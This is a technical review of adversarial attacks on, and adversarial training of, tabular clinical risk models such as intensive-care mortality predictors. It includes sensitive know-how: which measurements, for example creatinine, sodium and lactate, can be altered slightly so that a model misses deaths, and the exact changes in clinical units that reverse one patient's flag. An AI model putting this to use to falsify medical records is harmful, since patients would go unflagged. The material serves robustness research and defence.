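The penalty is elegant but works poorly. Suppose that raising the lowest pressure lowers the predicted risk. The attack raises it until it passes the highest, and the penalty then makes the next step lower it. The record moves back and forth across the boundary, and the attack may end on the invalid side. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto et al.) attributes CPGD's low success rate to this difficulty of producing a record that is both valid and misclassified.

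The step size is probably an equally important cause. CPGD follows a fixed schedule. With the ten iterations used in the published comparison, the step starts at a tenth of the budget and shrinks tenfold each time. If each step has the scheduled length, the ten steps together cover about 11% of the budget. Patient D's values could then move by only 0.028 standard deviations each, which would lower the score from 0.28 to 0.23 and leave the patient flagged.

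Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) starts with a step of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the penalised loss, or if the step is the same length as at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. To smooth the path, it uses momentum, combining three quarters of each newly proposed move with a quarter of the previous one. After every step, a repair operation recomputes any feature that a rule defines in terms of others. The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball, in case every promising direction from the original leads to invalid records.

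Simonetto and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. For TabNet, a network that selects features in stages, the full attack left a robust accuracy of 10.2% on the WiDS intensive-care data. Robust accuracy was 42.3% without the adaptive step, 20.7% without the start from the original record, and 17.5% without the random start. Removing the repair made almost no difference on WiDS, at 10.1%, but on the lending data it raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%. The repair acts only on rules that define one feature exactly, and it probably had little effect on WiDS because few of the rules there do so.

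### Genetic search, and the two combined

MOEVA, also from the 2021 framework, uses no gradient. It keeps a population of altered versions of one record and combines them to make new ones. If one version of patient D has a lower lactate and another has a higher blood pressure, a new version can have both. In each generation, the algorithm favours versions on which the model gives the true outcome a low probability, versions close to the original, and versions that break the rules least.

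MOEVA uses only the model's outputs, so it also works on decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere because their predictions change in jumps. It takes more computing time than CAPGD. With the published settings of 100 generations and 100 new candidates in each, MOEVA evaluates about 10,000 candidates per patient, whereas CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points.

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA on those the model still classifies correctly. It counts a success only if the final record satisfies the rules, lies within the budget and is misclassified. Across all datasets and models in the comparison, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where both MOEVA and a third attack failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 where the other two failed. On WiDS with TabNet, CAA took 25 seconds, compared with 77 for MOEVA alone.

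### How attack strength changes the result on WiDS

All the models in the next table had standard training, and every attack had an L2 budget of 0.5. Each figure is the percentage of deaths that the model still flagged. Besides TabNet and TabTransformer, the table covers RLN, which tunes the regularisation of each weight; STG, which learns to switch features off; and VIME, which first learns to fill in hidden values.

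| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

TabNet flags about 72 of 90 patients who died. It still flags 68 of them under the CPGD attack, so a developer who tried only CPGD would reasonably call the model robust. With the same patients and budget, TabNet flags only 9 under CAPGD and 5 under CAA. The choice of attack also affects which model looks best, because TabNet does better than TabTransformer under CPGD but much worse under CAPGD.

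CAPGD beats MOEVA on all five WiDS models, but not on every dataset. On the botnet data, TabNet's accuracy stayed at 96.1% under CAPGD but fell to zero under MOEVA. A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the gradient does not guide the attack to a successful perturbation, and robust accuracy looks the same in both cases.

Every such figure, including those for CAA, is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness. Results at larger budgets suggest that CAA misses some harmful records. A larger ball contains every record in a smaller one, so raising the budget cannot increase true robust accuracy. Yet TabNet's measured robust accuracy on WiDS rose from 1.9% at a budget of 1.0 to 5.2% at a budget of 5.0, because the search found fewer successful records even though the larger set contained at least as many.

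Invalid records also distort the figures. Simonetto and colleagues score an invalid record as correctly classified, assuming the system would reject it. If an attack pushes 60 of TabTransformer's 68 flagged patients below the threshold, but 55 of those records have a minimum above the maximum, only 5 attacks count. Robust accuracy is then 63 out of 90, or 70%, whereas counting all 60 would give 9%. Neither figure measures robustness against an attacker who knows the rules and works within them, because the search was not restricted to valid records.

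LowProFool, which penalises changes to important features, cannot handle relations between features. On WiDS, it left the scores of all five models unchanged to one decimal place. The published results don't separate records that failed to fool the model from those that fooled it but broke a rule, so they don't show why the attack failed.

### TabAttackBench and its one healthcare dataset

*TabAttackBench* compares attacks rather than defences. Only one of its eleven datasets, on breast cancer, is from healthcare. That dataset has 569 records and 30 numerical features, and the attacks ran on 114 of the records, so each record accounts for almost one percentage point of the results.

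He and colleagues trained a logistic regression and three neural networks, with accuracies from 90% to 97% on this dataset. They attacked each model with PGD and two simpler, related attacks: FGSM, which takes a single step of the full size, and BIM, which takes several steps but has no random start. They also used DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest L2 change that reverses a prediction. None of the five attacks has a mechanism for handling relations between features.

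On the breast cancer data, every attack changed more than 80% of the features on average. Even for the two attacks that look for small changes, 67% to 93% of the records produced were statistical outliers by a test based on the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 12% to 25% on a physics dataset in the same benchmark. He et al. suggest that the breast cancer records are tightly clustered, so a small shift is enough to move a record out of the cluster. If other clinical measurements are as closely related, a hospital could catch many of these attacks by checking whether a record's values fit together. An attacker who knew about the check could add it to the constraints the attack must satisfy, but the benchmark did not test that.

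FT-Transformer, one of the benchmark's networks, at first appeared to become more robust as the budget grew. BIM's success rate against it on the breast cancer data fell from about 35% to almost zero at the largest budget. He et al. suspected that the steps were too long and overshot the records that would fool the network. When they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the iterations to 20, without changing the network, the success rate stayed high at every budget.

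Another figure in the preprint is hard to reconcile with its stated settings. He and colleagues fixed PGD's L-infinity budget at 0.3 when comparing distances. With 30 features, a record perturbed within that budget can be at most 0.3 × √30 ≈ 1.64 from the original in L2 distance. They report an average of 2.11 for PGD on FT-Transformer and attribute this to how PGD optimises. But a working projection keeps every record within the budget regardless of the optimiser, so either the budget was larger in that run or the projection failed. Measuring each record's final distance, as CAA does, would catch such a fault.

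### Records that extend over time

Intensive-care data are often a time series, with a heart rate for each hour and a new blood test every few hours. PGD works unchanged on such data if the mask has an entry for every measurement at every hour. For example, someone who tampers with a record at hour 40 might be unable to change anything stored before then, so all the earlier entries would be immutable.

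Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a model of this kind to find the measurements where a small error would do most harm to a prediction, so that clinicians could take extra care over them. They used 37,559 series from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Each series had 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory values over 48 hours, and 11.1% of the patients died. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series in order and carries information forward from hour to hour. It had an AUC of 0.909, a recall of 81% and a precision of 41%.

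An attack that changes everything slightly would be useless for locating sensitive measurements. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for a change that reverses the prediction and involves few entries:

$$\min_{X'}\; \max\{Z_{\text{now}}(X')-Z_{\text{other}}(X'),\,0\}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|X'_{ij}-X_{ij}|.$$

Z<sub>now</sub> is the network's score for the outcome it currently predicts, and Z<sub>other</sub> is its score for the opposite outcome. The first term reaches zero when the prediction is about to switch. The second term is a constant λ times the L1 norm of the changes, which is the sum of their absolute values. After each gradient step, the algorithm removes any change smaller than λ and shrinks the rest by λ. With λ at 0.05, changes of 0.03 and 0.12 become 0 and 0.07. Most entries end up unchanged. The algorithm has no fixed perturbation budget. Sun and colleagues tried several values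 of λ for each patient and kept the altered record with the best balance between the largest change and the number of entries changed.

Sun and colleagues could reverse the prediction for more than half of the patients correctly predicted to survive by changing 3% of the entries, each by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A record has 19 × 48 = 912 entries, so 3% is about 27. They had first removed outliers, which limits each measurement's range to at most four times its interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the values), so a change of 0.15 is at most 0.6 of that span. If the middle half of sodium values spanned 5 mmol/L, the change would be at most 3 mmol/L, which a clinician could easily overlook.

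Making the model miss a patient who died, the only direction that the WiDS benchmark tests, was harder.

The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours. Creatinine ranked as the most sensitive measurement for making the model miss a death, followed by sodium and lactate. For making it falsely predict one, the top three were sodium, the partial pressure of carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, and lactate ranked sixteenth of nineteen. These rankings are an imperfect guide to sensitivity because the score multiplies how often the attack changed an entry by the largest change it made there in any patient. A measurement therefore ranks higher if the attack had to change it a lot, even though a truly sensitive one would need only a small change.

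Sun and colleagues say they did not enforce strict constraints, which in these data makes the attack look easier than it would be. Blood pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate are linked by a chemical equation, so an attack that changes only one of them can produce an impossible blood gas. Sun and colleagues also filled each missing hour with the average of the patient's own measured values, so a single creatinine result could supply many of the 48 hourly entries. The attack could change one filled-in hour without changing the result it came from, which no real error or falsification would do. Changing the result itself would move every entry that depends on it. A perturbation set built this way, with laboratory results instead of table cells as the unit of change, might be more or less damaging than the published attack.

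### Foundation models for tables

Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, need no fitting to the hospital's own data. Developers train them in advance on many synthetic tables. At prediction time, the model receives a set of labelled records, called the context, and the new patient's record, and predicts the outcome in one pass. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on WiDS. They kept the L2 budget of 0.5 and left the context unaltered. They also attacked a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence. The next table gives the share of deaths that each model still flagged, with STG for comparison.

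| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 80.4 | not applicable | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 49.3 | not applicable | 11.0 |
| STG | 77.6 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

Under CAA, the foundation models and XGBoost all miss more than half of the patients they had flagged, while STG misses less than a fifth. Adding the genetic search to CAPGD lowers robust accuracy by a further 18 points for TabPFNv2, but by less than one point for STG. More search generations lowered TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on WiDS further, so the 30.8% figure is probably still too favourable.

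Results on other kinds of attack don't carry over to projected gradient descent. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN outperformed XGBoost on average in all nine test conditions across 49 datasets, but those conditions appear to poison the training data or transform the features. None seems to involve a search for the permitted change to a patient's record that most increases the model's loss.

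Djilani and colleagues also used the foundation models as substitutes in black-box attacks on other models. WiDS records altered to attack TabICL cut the random forest's figure from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%. Direct attacks caused larger drops in both. An attacker targeting a foundation model didn't need its exact context. On WiDS, a tenth of the context, or a fresh sample from the same training data, worked almost as well. Keeping a model's parameters and reference records secret would therefore give only limited protection against someone who holds similar patient data.

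## Adversarial training for neural networks, logistic regression and decision trees

Adversarial training runs an attack during fitting to find the worst permitted version of each record, and the method depends on the model. For logistic regression, a formula gives that version exactly. Neural networks usually require a gradient-based search such as PGD. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so they need other methods.

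### The training loop for a neural network

Standard training takes a small batch of records at a time, perhaps 256 patients, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the average loss on that batch. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs. Adversarial training adds an attack to each round:

1. Take the next batch of patients with their recorded outcomes.
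2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each record to find a permitted version with a high loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered records, using the original outcomes.
4. Keep the altered records fixed and adjust the weights to reduce that loss.
5. Move to the next batch, and attack every record again in the next epoch.

The attack has to be repeated because an altered record exploits the network's current weights. If the network relies mainly on lactate, the attack mainly changes lactate. Training then reduces the network's reliance on lactate, perhaps in favour of creatinine, and the next attack changes creatinine. Records altered once, before training, would prepare the network only for the first attack.

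The developer chooses the perturbation budget, the number and length of the attack steps, and the share of records to alter. If the steps are too few or too short, the attack misses the worst versions of the records, and the network becomes robust only to a weak attack. Altering only some of the records usually preserves more performance on unaltered records than altering all of them, but makes the network somewhat less robust.

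*Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, gives a complete example of these choices. The network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and trained for 100 epochs on 500 synthetic records with five features. In every epoch, PGD altered each record within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, using ten steps of 0.01, just enough to reach the limit if every step went in the same direction. Attacks fooled this network about as often as one with standard training. Scholten suggests that the training attack was too mild, and the test attacks used budgets of up to 1.0. Each dataset had only 25 test records, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit at small budgets.

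Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a weight update, because both run the records through the network and compute a gradient. Training with ten steps per record therefore takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, and using five random starting points raises that to about 51 times. This is practical for a small network trained on a hospital table.

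Searches that respect all of a table's rules can be far slower. The graph search that Kireev and colleagues use to attack fraud-detection models needs thousands of model evaluations and can take seconds per record. At one second per record, one pass through a table the size of the WiDS data (91,713 patients) would take over 25 hours, and 100 epochs about 106 days.

They therefore train against a larger, simpler set on which PGD can run. If a table has one column for each admission source, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others, the larger set also permits fractions, such as 0.5 for "emergency department" and 0.5 for "transfer". No real record looks like this, but the set still contains every real record within the attacker's budget.

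The simplification also treats every change of category as if it took no more effort than the easiest one. Suppose falsely recording an admission as an emergency takes 1 unit of effort, while faking a transfer takes 20 because the other hospital has its own records. Training would count both as 1, and the network would learn to rely less on transfers even though few attackers could fake one. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate effort value for each change and requires the fractions to add up to one. On three financial datasets, this gave higher accuracy than the earlier method on both unaltered and attacked records.

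Tabular foundation models need a different adversarial training procedure because a hospital doesn't normally fit their weights. Djilani and colleagues keep the weights fixed and repeatedly replace records in the context with attacked versions. According to Scholten, this worked better than adversarially adjusting the weights, but the foundation models remained less robust than adversarially trained specialised networks.

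### Logistic regression needs no search

Let y be +1 for a patient who died and −1 for one who survived. The model's score is z = b + Σ w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>, where b is the intercept and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of feature j. The margin m = yz is positive if the prediction is on the correct side of 50%, and the loss is log(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). Since the loss falls as the margin rises, an attacker maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

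If the attacker changes feature j by δ<sub>j</sub>, the margin changes by yw<sub>j</sub>δ<sub>j</sub>. Under an L-infinity budget, each mutable feature has its own limit, |δ<sub>j</sub>| ≤ ε<sub>j</sub>, and the attacker can choose each change separately. The best choice is always the full amount in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε<sub>j</sub>|w<sub>j</sub>|. Writing M for the list of mutable features, the largest possible loss is

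$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L=\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(-m+\sum_{j\in M}\varepsilon_j|w_j|\Big)\Big).$$

For patient D, who died, the earlier budget of 0.25 lowers the margin from 0.28 to −0.17 and raises the loss from 0.563 to 0.782. The absolute weights of the three mutable features add up to 1.8, so the smallest budget that reverses the decision is 0.28/1.8 = 0.156. In clinical units, that is a change of 0.31 mmol/L in lactate, 0.19 mg/dL in creatinine and 3.1 mmHg in systolic pressure, each in the direction that lowers the margin.

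*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that, when the perturbation is bounded by ε in any norm, the attacker lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights. The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 norm is its own dual.

The developer can put this formula directly into the training objective and choose the weights that minimise its average over all patients. The objective is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that PGD has no advantage over a single full-length step, which already finds the worst record. For patient D, one step of 0.25 gives the same result as the three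 shorter steps and the projection.

Fitting the weights is still slow with ordinary gradient descent, because the absolute values put a kink in the objective wherever a weight is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues remove the kinks by introducing an extra variable for the norm of the weights. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations with the original objective, but twice as many with the new one, or about 1.4 times as many with momentum.

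The formula also gives a guarantee for each patient. If each of patient D's three mutable features changes by less than 0.156 standard deviations, this model will still flag the patient. The guarantee also holds under further domain constraints, since they only reduce the set of records available to the attacker, but the nearest valid record that the model would not flag may then be more than 0.156 away.

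A hospital can calculate these distances for its existing logistic regression, whether or not the developer used adversarial training. Adversarial training is meant to increase them for as many patients as possible. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger change, a mistyped age or a deleted lactate result. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the original prediction was right. For example, a model with every weight at zero would be perfectly robust because it would give all patients the same risk.

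The formula does not penalize the weights of immutable features. Suppose training raises the weight of age from 0.6 to 1.0. Patient D is one standard deviation older than average, so the score rises by 0.4 and the distance to a reversed decision grows from 0.156 to 0.378. For a patient one standard deviation younger than average, the same change lowers the score by 0.4, which makes a death harder to predict. When only laboratory values and vital signs are mutable, adversarial training therefore makes a model rely more on age, sex and other fixed characteristics.

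### The link to the lasso

The lasso is a standard method for preventing a model from fitting noise. It adds a penalty λΣ|w<sub>j</sub>| to the average loss, which shrinks the weights and sets some to exactly zero. L-infinity adversarial training puts the same sum of absolute weights inside each patient's loss, so the penalty depends on how well the model predicts that patient.

The next table uses the weights of patient D's three mutable features, with ε and λ both at 0.25.

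| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Added by adversarial training | Added by the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (confident and correct) | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| 0.28 (patient D) | 0.563 | 0.219 | 0.45 |
| −3 (confident and wrong) | 3.049 | 0.433 | 0.45 |

Adversarial training almost stops penalising the weights once the model predicts a patient confidently and correctly. In a small dataset, a model may separate all the deaths from all the survivors, with every patient further than the perturbation budget from the decision boundary. Larger weights then reduce the adversarial loss, so the weights can grow without limit unless a penalty such as lasso is added.

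Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar difference in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a probability. If there are more features than patients, adversarial training fits the training data perfectly, including the noise, at every budget below some threshold, while the lasso approaches a perfect fit only as its penalty approaches zero.

When there are more patients than features, as is more usual, the two methods can be almost identical. Ribeiro and colleagues compared them on data from 442 patients with diabetes, predicting how far the disease would progress from ten features, such as age, body mass index and blood measurements. As they increased the budget or the penalty, the two sets of weights shrank along nearly the same paths. They prove an exact match for part of the path if the features have an average of zero and the outcome is never negative, and an approximate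 match if the features are also symmetrically distributed. Many laboratory values are skewed, so the match could be looser in clinical data.

The main practical advantage of adversarial training over the lasso is that its setting is easier to choose. The theory behind the lasso calls for a penalty, λ, that grows with the noise in the outcome, which the developer doesn't know. Developers therefore usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model repeatedly, each time leaving out part of the data, and keep the λ that gives the best predictions for the omitted patients. This is unreliable in a small study. With 80 patients and the WiDS death rate, there would be about seven deaths, so each of five parts would contain only one or two.

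The corresponding budget for adversarial training doesn't depend on the noise level. In the 2024 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues use a default that a developer can find by simulation. The developer repeatedly generates random outcomes unrelated to the features and, each time, finds the smallest budget at which adversarial training would set every weight to zero. The default is the smallest budget that is large enough in 95% of the repetitions, so the model usually ignores pure noise.

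With this default, adversarial training predicted about as well as the cross-validated lasso on a range of regression datasets. On one dataset, which had the genomes of only 504 lines of wheat, it explained 35% of the variation in a trait, compared with 38% for the lasso. When Ribeiro and colleagues attacked the test records with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, adversarial training did better than the lasso on all seven datasets. On the diabetes data, it still explained 20% of the variation, compared with 4% for the lasso. But cross-validation had chosen the lasso's penalty for performance on clean data. The two paths agree closely on the diabetes data, so a lasso with a stronger penalty would probably have closed much of the gap.

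A default budget that prevents overfitting may be far too small to protect patients. For independent, standardised features, the simulation gives a budget of about 0.17 with 442 patients and ten features, but only about 0.015 with a table as large as WiDS, which is a lactate change of 0.03 mmol/L on patient D's scale. A developer who wants protection against laboratory error still has to base the budget on clinical limits.

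Later work extends these ideas to kernel methods, which predict a patient's outcome from their similarity to patients in the training data and can fit curved relationships. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) builds on the results for linear models. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes training kernel methods against changes in the original features as an open problem. The exact formula no longer applies, so the paper proposes an approximation for small budgets that minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

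### Robust splits in decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether lactate is above 4.0, and gives the same prediction to every patient who ends up in the same leaf. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Trees often predict well on clinical tables, so developers can't simply avoid them. In the comparisons above, XGBoost correctly predicted more of the WiDS deaths on unaltered records than any of the neural networks did.

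Robust splitting accounts for the attack when choosing each split in a decision tree. Suppose five patients survived with lactates of 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 mmol/L, and five died with lactates of 2.2, 3.6, 3.9, 4.4 and 5.0. An ordinary tree would split at 2.1, which classifies all ten correctly. If an attacker can change lactate by 0.5, the patients at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2 can all cross the threshold, so only six remain correct. A split at 2.9 misclassifies the patient who died with a lactate of 2.2, but it classifies the other nine correctly with or without an attack, because their lactates are all more than 0.5 from the threshold.

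For every candidate split, the algorithm assumes that patients within the budget of the threshold go to whichever side increases the loss most, and that the others stay on their own side. It then picks the split with the lowest worst-case loss. Most of this work uses the L-infinity norm, which gives every feature its own limit. Under an L2 budget, a change that carries a patient across a lactate threshold would leave less of the budget for crossing a creatinine threshold further down the tree, so the algorithm could no longer judge the splits one at a time.

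Boosting adds up many trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it, so an attacker has to find a single record on which the combined prediction does badly. Kireev and colleagues describe two approaches from 2019. Chen and colleagues approximately solve the min-max problem at each split, while Andriushchenko and Hein minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can provide a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change can reverse the prediction.

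The simplest upper bound takes the worst case for each tree separately and adds them up. Suppose the first of two trees contributes +0.5 to patient D's score, or −0.1 if lactate falls below 4.6. The second contributes +0.3, or −0.3 if lactate rises above 5.4. The worst cases add up to −0.4, so the bound doesn't prove that the patient stays flagged. But lactate can't be below 4.6 and above 5.4 at once, so the true worst case is +0.2 in either direction and the patient does stay flagged. The bound proves robustness only when it is positive, and a negative result is inconclusive.

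Under an L-infinity budget, the exact worst case is easy to compute for stumps, which are trees with a single split. The algorithm groups the stumps by feature, finds the worst permitted value of each feature, and adds the results. In this example, both trees are stumps that split on lactate, so grouping them gives the correct +0.2.

Research on robust trees has often used the Wisconsin breast cancer data. Kireev and colleagues criticise this choice because patients have no reason to deceive a cancer test and would find it hard to alter measurements from images that doctors take. They tested robust trees on financial data instead.

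### Carrying robustness from a network to trees

Kireev and colleagues also use a network's adversarial training to protect trees. They divide each numerical feature into ten bins, so that every feature becomes categorical. The first layer of the network represents each category by a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Training alternates between fitting the rest of the network on unaltered records and adjusting the embeddings on attacked ones.

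If an attacker can easily replace one category with another, this training tends to bring their embeddings together, because the network then gives similar predictions for both. A tree can still split between two values however close they are, so the next step merges embeddings that are closer than a chosen distance and replaces them with their average. An ordinary tree algorithm then trains on the merged values. In a hospital table, if clerks could easily record "emergency department" instead of "direct admission", this step might merge the two into a single category.

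The table shows the percentage of records that each model classified correctly in two fraud-detection tasks. The datasets had equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine cases, so guessing would score 50%. The attacker could spend $10 changing each payment record and $1 changing each bank account record, enough for most of the permitted changes. LightGBM is a boosting method similar to XGBoost.

| Model | Payments, clean | Payments, attacked | Accounts, clean | Accounts, attacked |
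|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, standard | 83.6 | 48.0 | 72.3 | 42.8 |
| Random forest, robust splits (Chen) | 69.0 | 69.0 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Random forest, robust embeddings | 81.0 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| LightGBM, standard | 81.2 | 53.9 | 74.1 | 49.2 |
| LightGBM, robust embeddings | 79.3 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| Boosted stumps, standard | 66.9 | 44.7 | 74.1 | 46.8 |
| Boosted stumps, L1 robust training | 52.4 | 11.1 | 64.8 | 33.5 |
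| Boosted stumps, robust embeddings | 66.3 | 66.3 | 68.1 | 67.7 |

Robust embeddings protected LightGBM on the payments data but lowered its clean accuracy by about two points there and by six points on the accounts data. Robust splits also stopped the attack completely, but lowered the random forest's clean accuracy on payments by almost 15 points. Stumps trained against L1 changes did worse under attack than stumps with standard training. These older methods train against changes measured by a norm, whereas the test attack had a dollar budget, so the comparison mostly shows what happens when the changes assumed in training differ from those the real attack can make.

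The random forest with robust embeddings has exactly the same accuracy with and without an attack. A forest that ignored every feature the attacker can change would too, so the equal accuracies don't show how much information from those features remains after the merging.

The method is also much faster. For the boosted stumps on the payments data, training the embeddings took 9.5 minutes and fitting the stumps took a few seconds more, compared with almost four hours for the L1 method. None of the three datasets in the study is clinical.

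### Raw inputs and derived features

Derived features have to be recomputed from the perturbed raw values during training as well as during an attack. A nurse enters individual blood pressure readings, but the model might use the day's minimum, the trend since admission and a severity score.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in credit-card fraud. The model was a set of boosted trees with about 250 derived features, such as the number of payments with a card in the past 24 hours. The data covered about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent.

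A fraudster can change the amount or time of a payment, hide its location or switch to another stolen card, and each change affects several derived features. Some of these features are easy to update exactly. If a card's payments in the past hour total $1,200 and the fraudster lowers the current one from $100 to $50, the total becomes $1,150. Updating the total is harder when the time of a payment changes, because different payments may then fall within the past hour. Recomputing such features inside the training loop would take too long, so Melo and colleagues trained separate models to estimate them and dropped the features they estimated badly.

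The main model first trains on unaltered payments. A repeated loop then selects 5% of the fraudulent payments and searches for the permitted changes to raw features that lower each payment's fraud score the most. It updates the derived features, adds the altered payments to the training data and continues boosting. No step needs a gradient through the trees. Attacking a larger share of the fraudulent payments raised robustness faster at first, but the final robustness was similar and performance on unaltered payments was lower.

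Melo and colleagues measured performance by the part of the AUC where the model flags at most 1% of genuine payments, since a bank can't investigate many false alarms. Moderate attacks reduced the standard model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage. It also reduced performance on unaltered payments by between 4% and 7%, and the loss was largest after training on the strongest attacks.

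Training on stronger attacks didn't always give a more robust model. Against small attacks, a model trained without card switches performed better than models trained with them. The test attacks used the same kinds of change as the training attacks, so the results don't show how the model would perform against a new type of fraud.

This isn't clinical evidence. A bank sees fraudsters adapt to its model and can estimate the cost of a stolen card, but hospitals have no comparable record of attacks. The method would also apply to clinical data, and some clinical features would be easier to handle because software can recompute a daily minimum or a severity score exactly and quickly.

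### Surviving an attack and proving robustness

Scholten found a clear case of an attack that made a model look more robust than it was on the Wisconsin breast cancer data. The foundation model TabPFN correctly classified 139 of the 142 test patients. A direct PGD attack with 20 steps, ten random starts and an L-infinity budget of 0.5 standard deviations fooled it on only 24 of those, which would suggest a robust accuracy of 81%.

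The same attack made a logistic regression misclassify 94 patients. Scholten then gave those 94 altered records to TabPFN, which misclassified about 91 of them. Even if this count includes all three patients whom TabPFN had already misclassified, perturbations within the budget can reverse at least 88 of its 139 correct predictions. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 36%. The harmful records were within the perturbation set, but the attack using TabPFN's own gradient didn't find them.

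The corresponding figure for logistic regression is 30%. This is its actual robust accuracy, because PGD finds the worst perturbed record for a linear model. TabPFN's 36% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. Attacks on linear models also transferred well to TabPFN on a spam dataset, but less reliably on some other datasets when the perturbation budget was small. On a dataset of survival after breast cancer surgery, too few attacks succeeded to draw a conclusion.

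Formal verification describes the model and the perturbation set as a system of equations and inequalities, then checks whether any permitted record gets the wrong prediction. For a network built from piecewise-linear units, a solver for mixed-integer linear programs can in principle either find such a record or prove that there is none. Linear domain constraints, such as the 30 relations in the WiDS data, would fit directly into such a program.

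These methods become very slow for large or complex models, which is why Scholten relied on attacks for TabPFN. A verifier can also leave some patients undecided because it runs out of time or uses a quick bound that is too pessimistic, like the sum of separate worst cases for trees. Suppose 90 patients died, an attack fails to change the flags of 48 of them, and a verifier can prove that 30 will stay flagged. True robust accuracy is then between 33% and 53%, and resolving the remaining 18 cases requires a stronger attack or a more precise proof.

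Adversarial training with PGD gives no such proof for a neural network, because it only reduces the loss on the perturbed records that PGD finds. For logistic regression and boosted stumps under an L-infinity budget, a simple calculation for each patient gives the proof. A hospital that needs a guarantee therefore has a reason to prefer these simpler models, if they perform well enough on unperturbed records.

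## How much robustness has been measured on clinical data

On the WiDS intensive-care data, adversarial training made TabTransformer much harder to fool, helped RLN and VIME slightly, and made STG easier to fool. TabNet began flagging nearly every patient, which made its robustness appear to improve the most. These results come from two 2024 papers by the same group, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and *Tabular Bench*. Readers need the appendices of both to interpret the headline figures correctly.

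### The WiDS experiment

Simonetto and colleagues trained each of the five networks twice on the 91,713 WiDS patients, once on the original records and once with PGD altering records during training. They then used CAA to attack both versions, with the same L2 budget of 0.5 and constraints as before, on the records of patients who died and whom the network had correctly flagged.

CAA is a stronger attack than the PGD used in training, so a good result against it means more than resistance to the attack the network trained on.

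The table gives the percentage of deaths that each network flagged.

| Network | Standard, no attack | Standard, CAA | Adversarial, no attack | Adversarial, CAA | Change under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 45.9 | 77.3 | 65.1 | +19.2 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 66.6 | +5.7 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 50.3 | 72.1 | 52.1 | +1.8 |
| STG | 77.6 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 45.2 | −18.6 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 5.3 | 98.4 | 58.4 | +53.1 |

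TabTransformer shows the most convincing gain from adversarial training. Of 90 patients who died, the standard version flags 68 without an attack and 41 under attack. The adversarially trained version flags 70 without an attack, and 59 of those stay flagged under attack.

The smaller gains are less certain, and VIME's 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. Simonetto and colleagues repeated each attack with five random seeds, and the results varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point. But each network's clean recall is identical in all five runs, which suggests that they attacked the same trained network every time. If so, the published spread leaves out the variation that usually comes from retraining a network from different starting weights.

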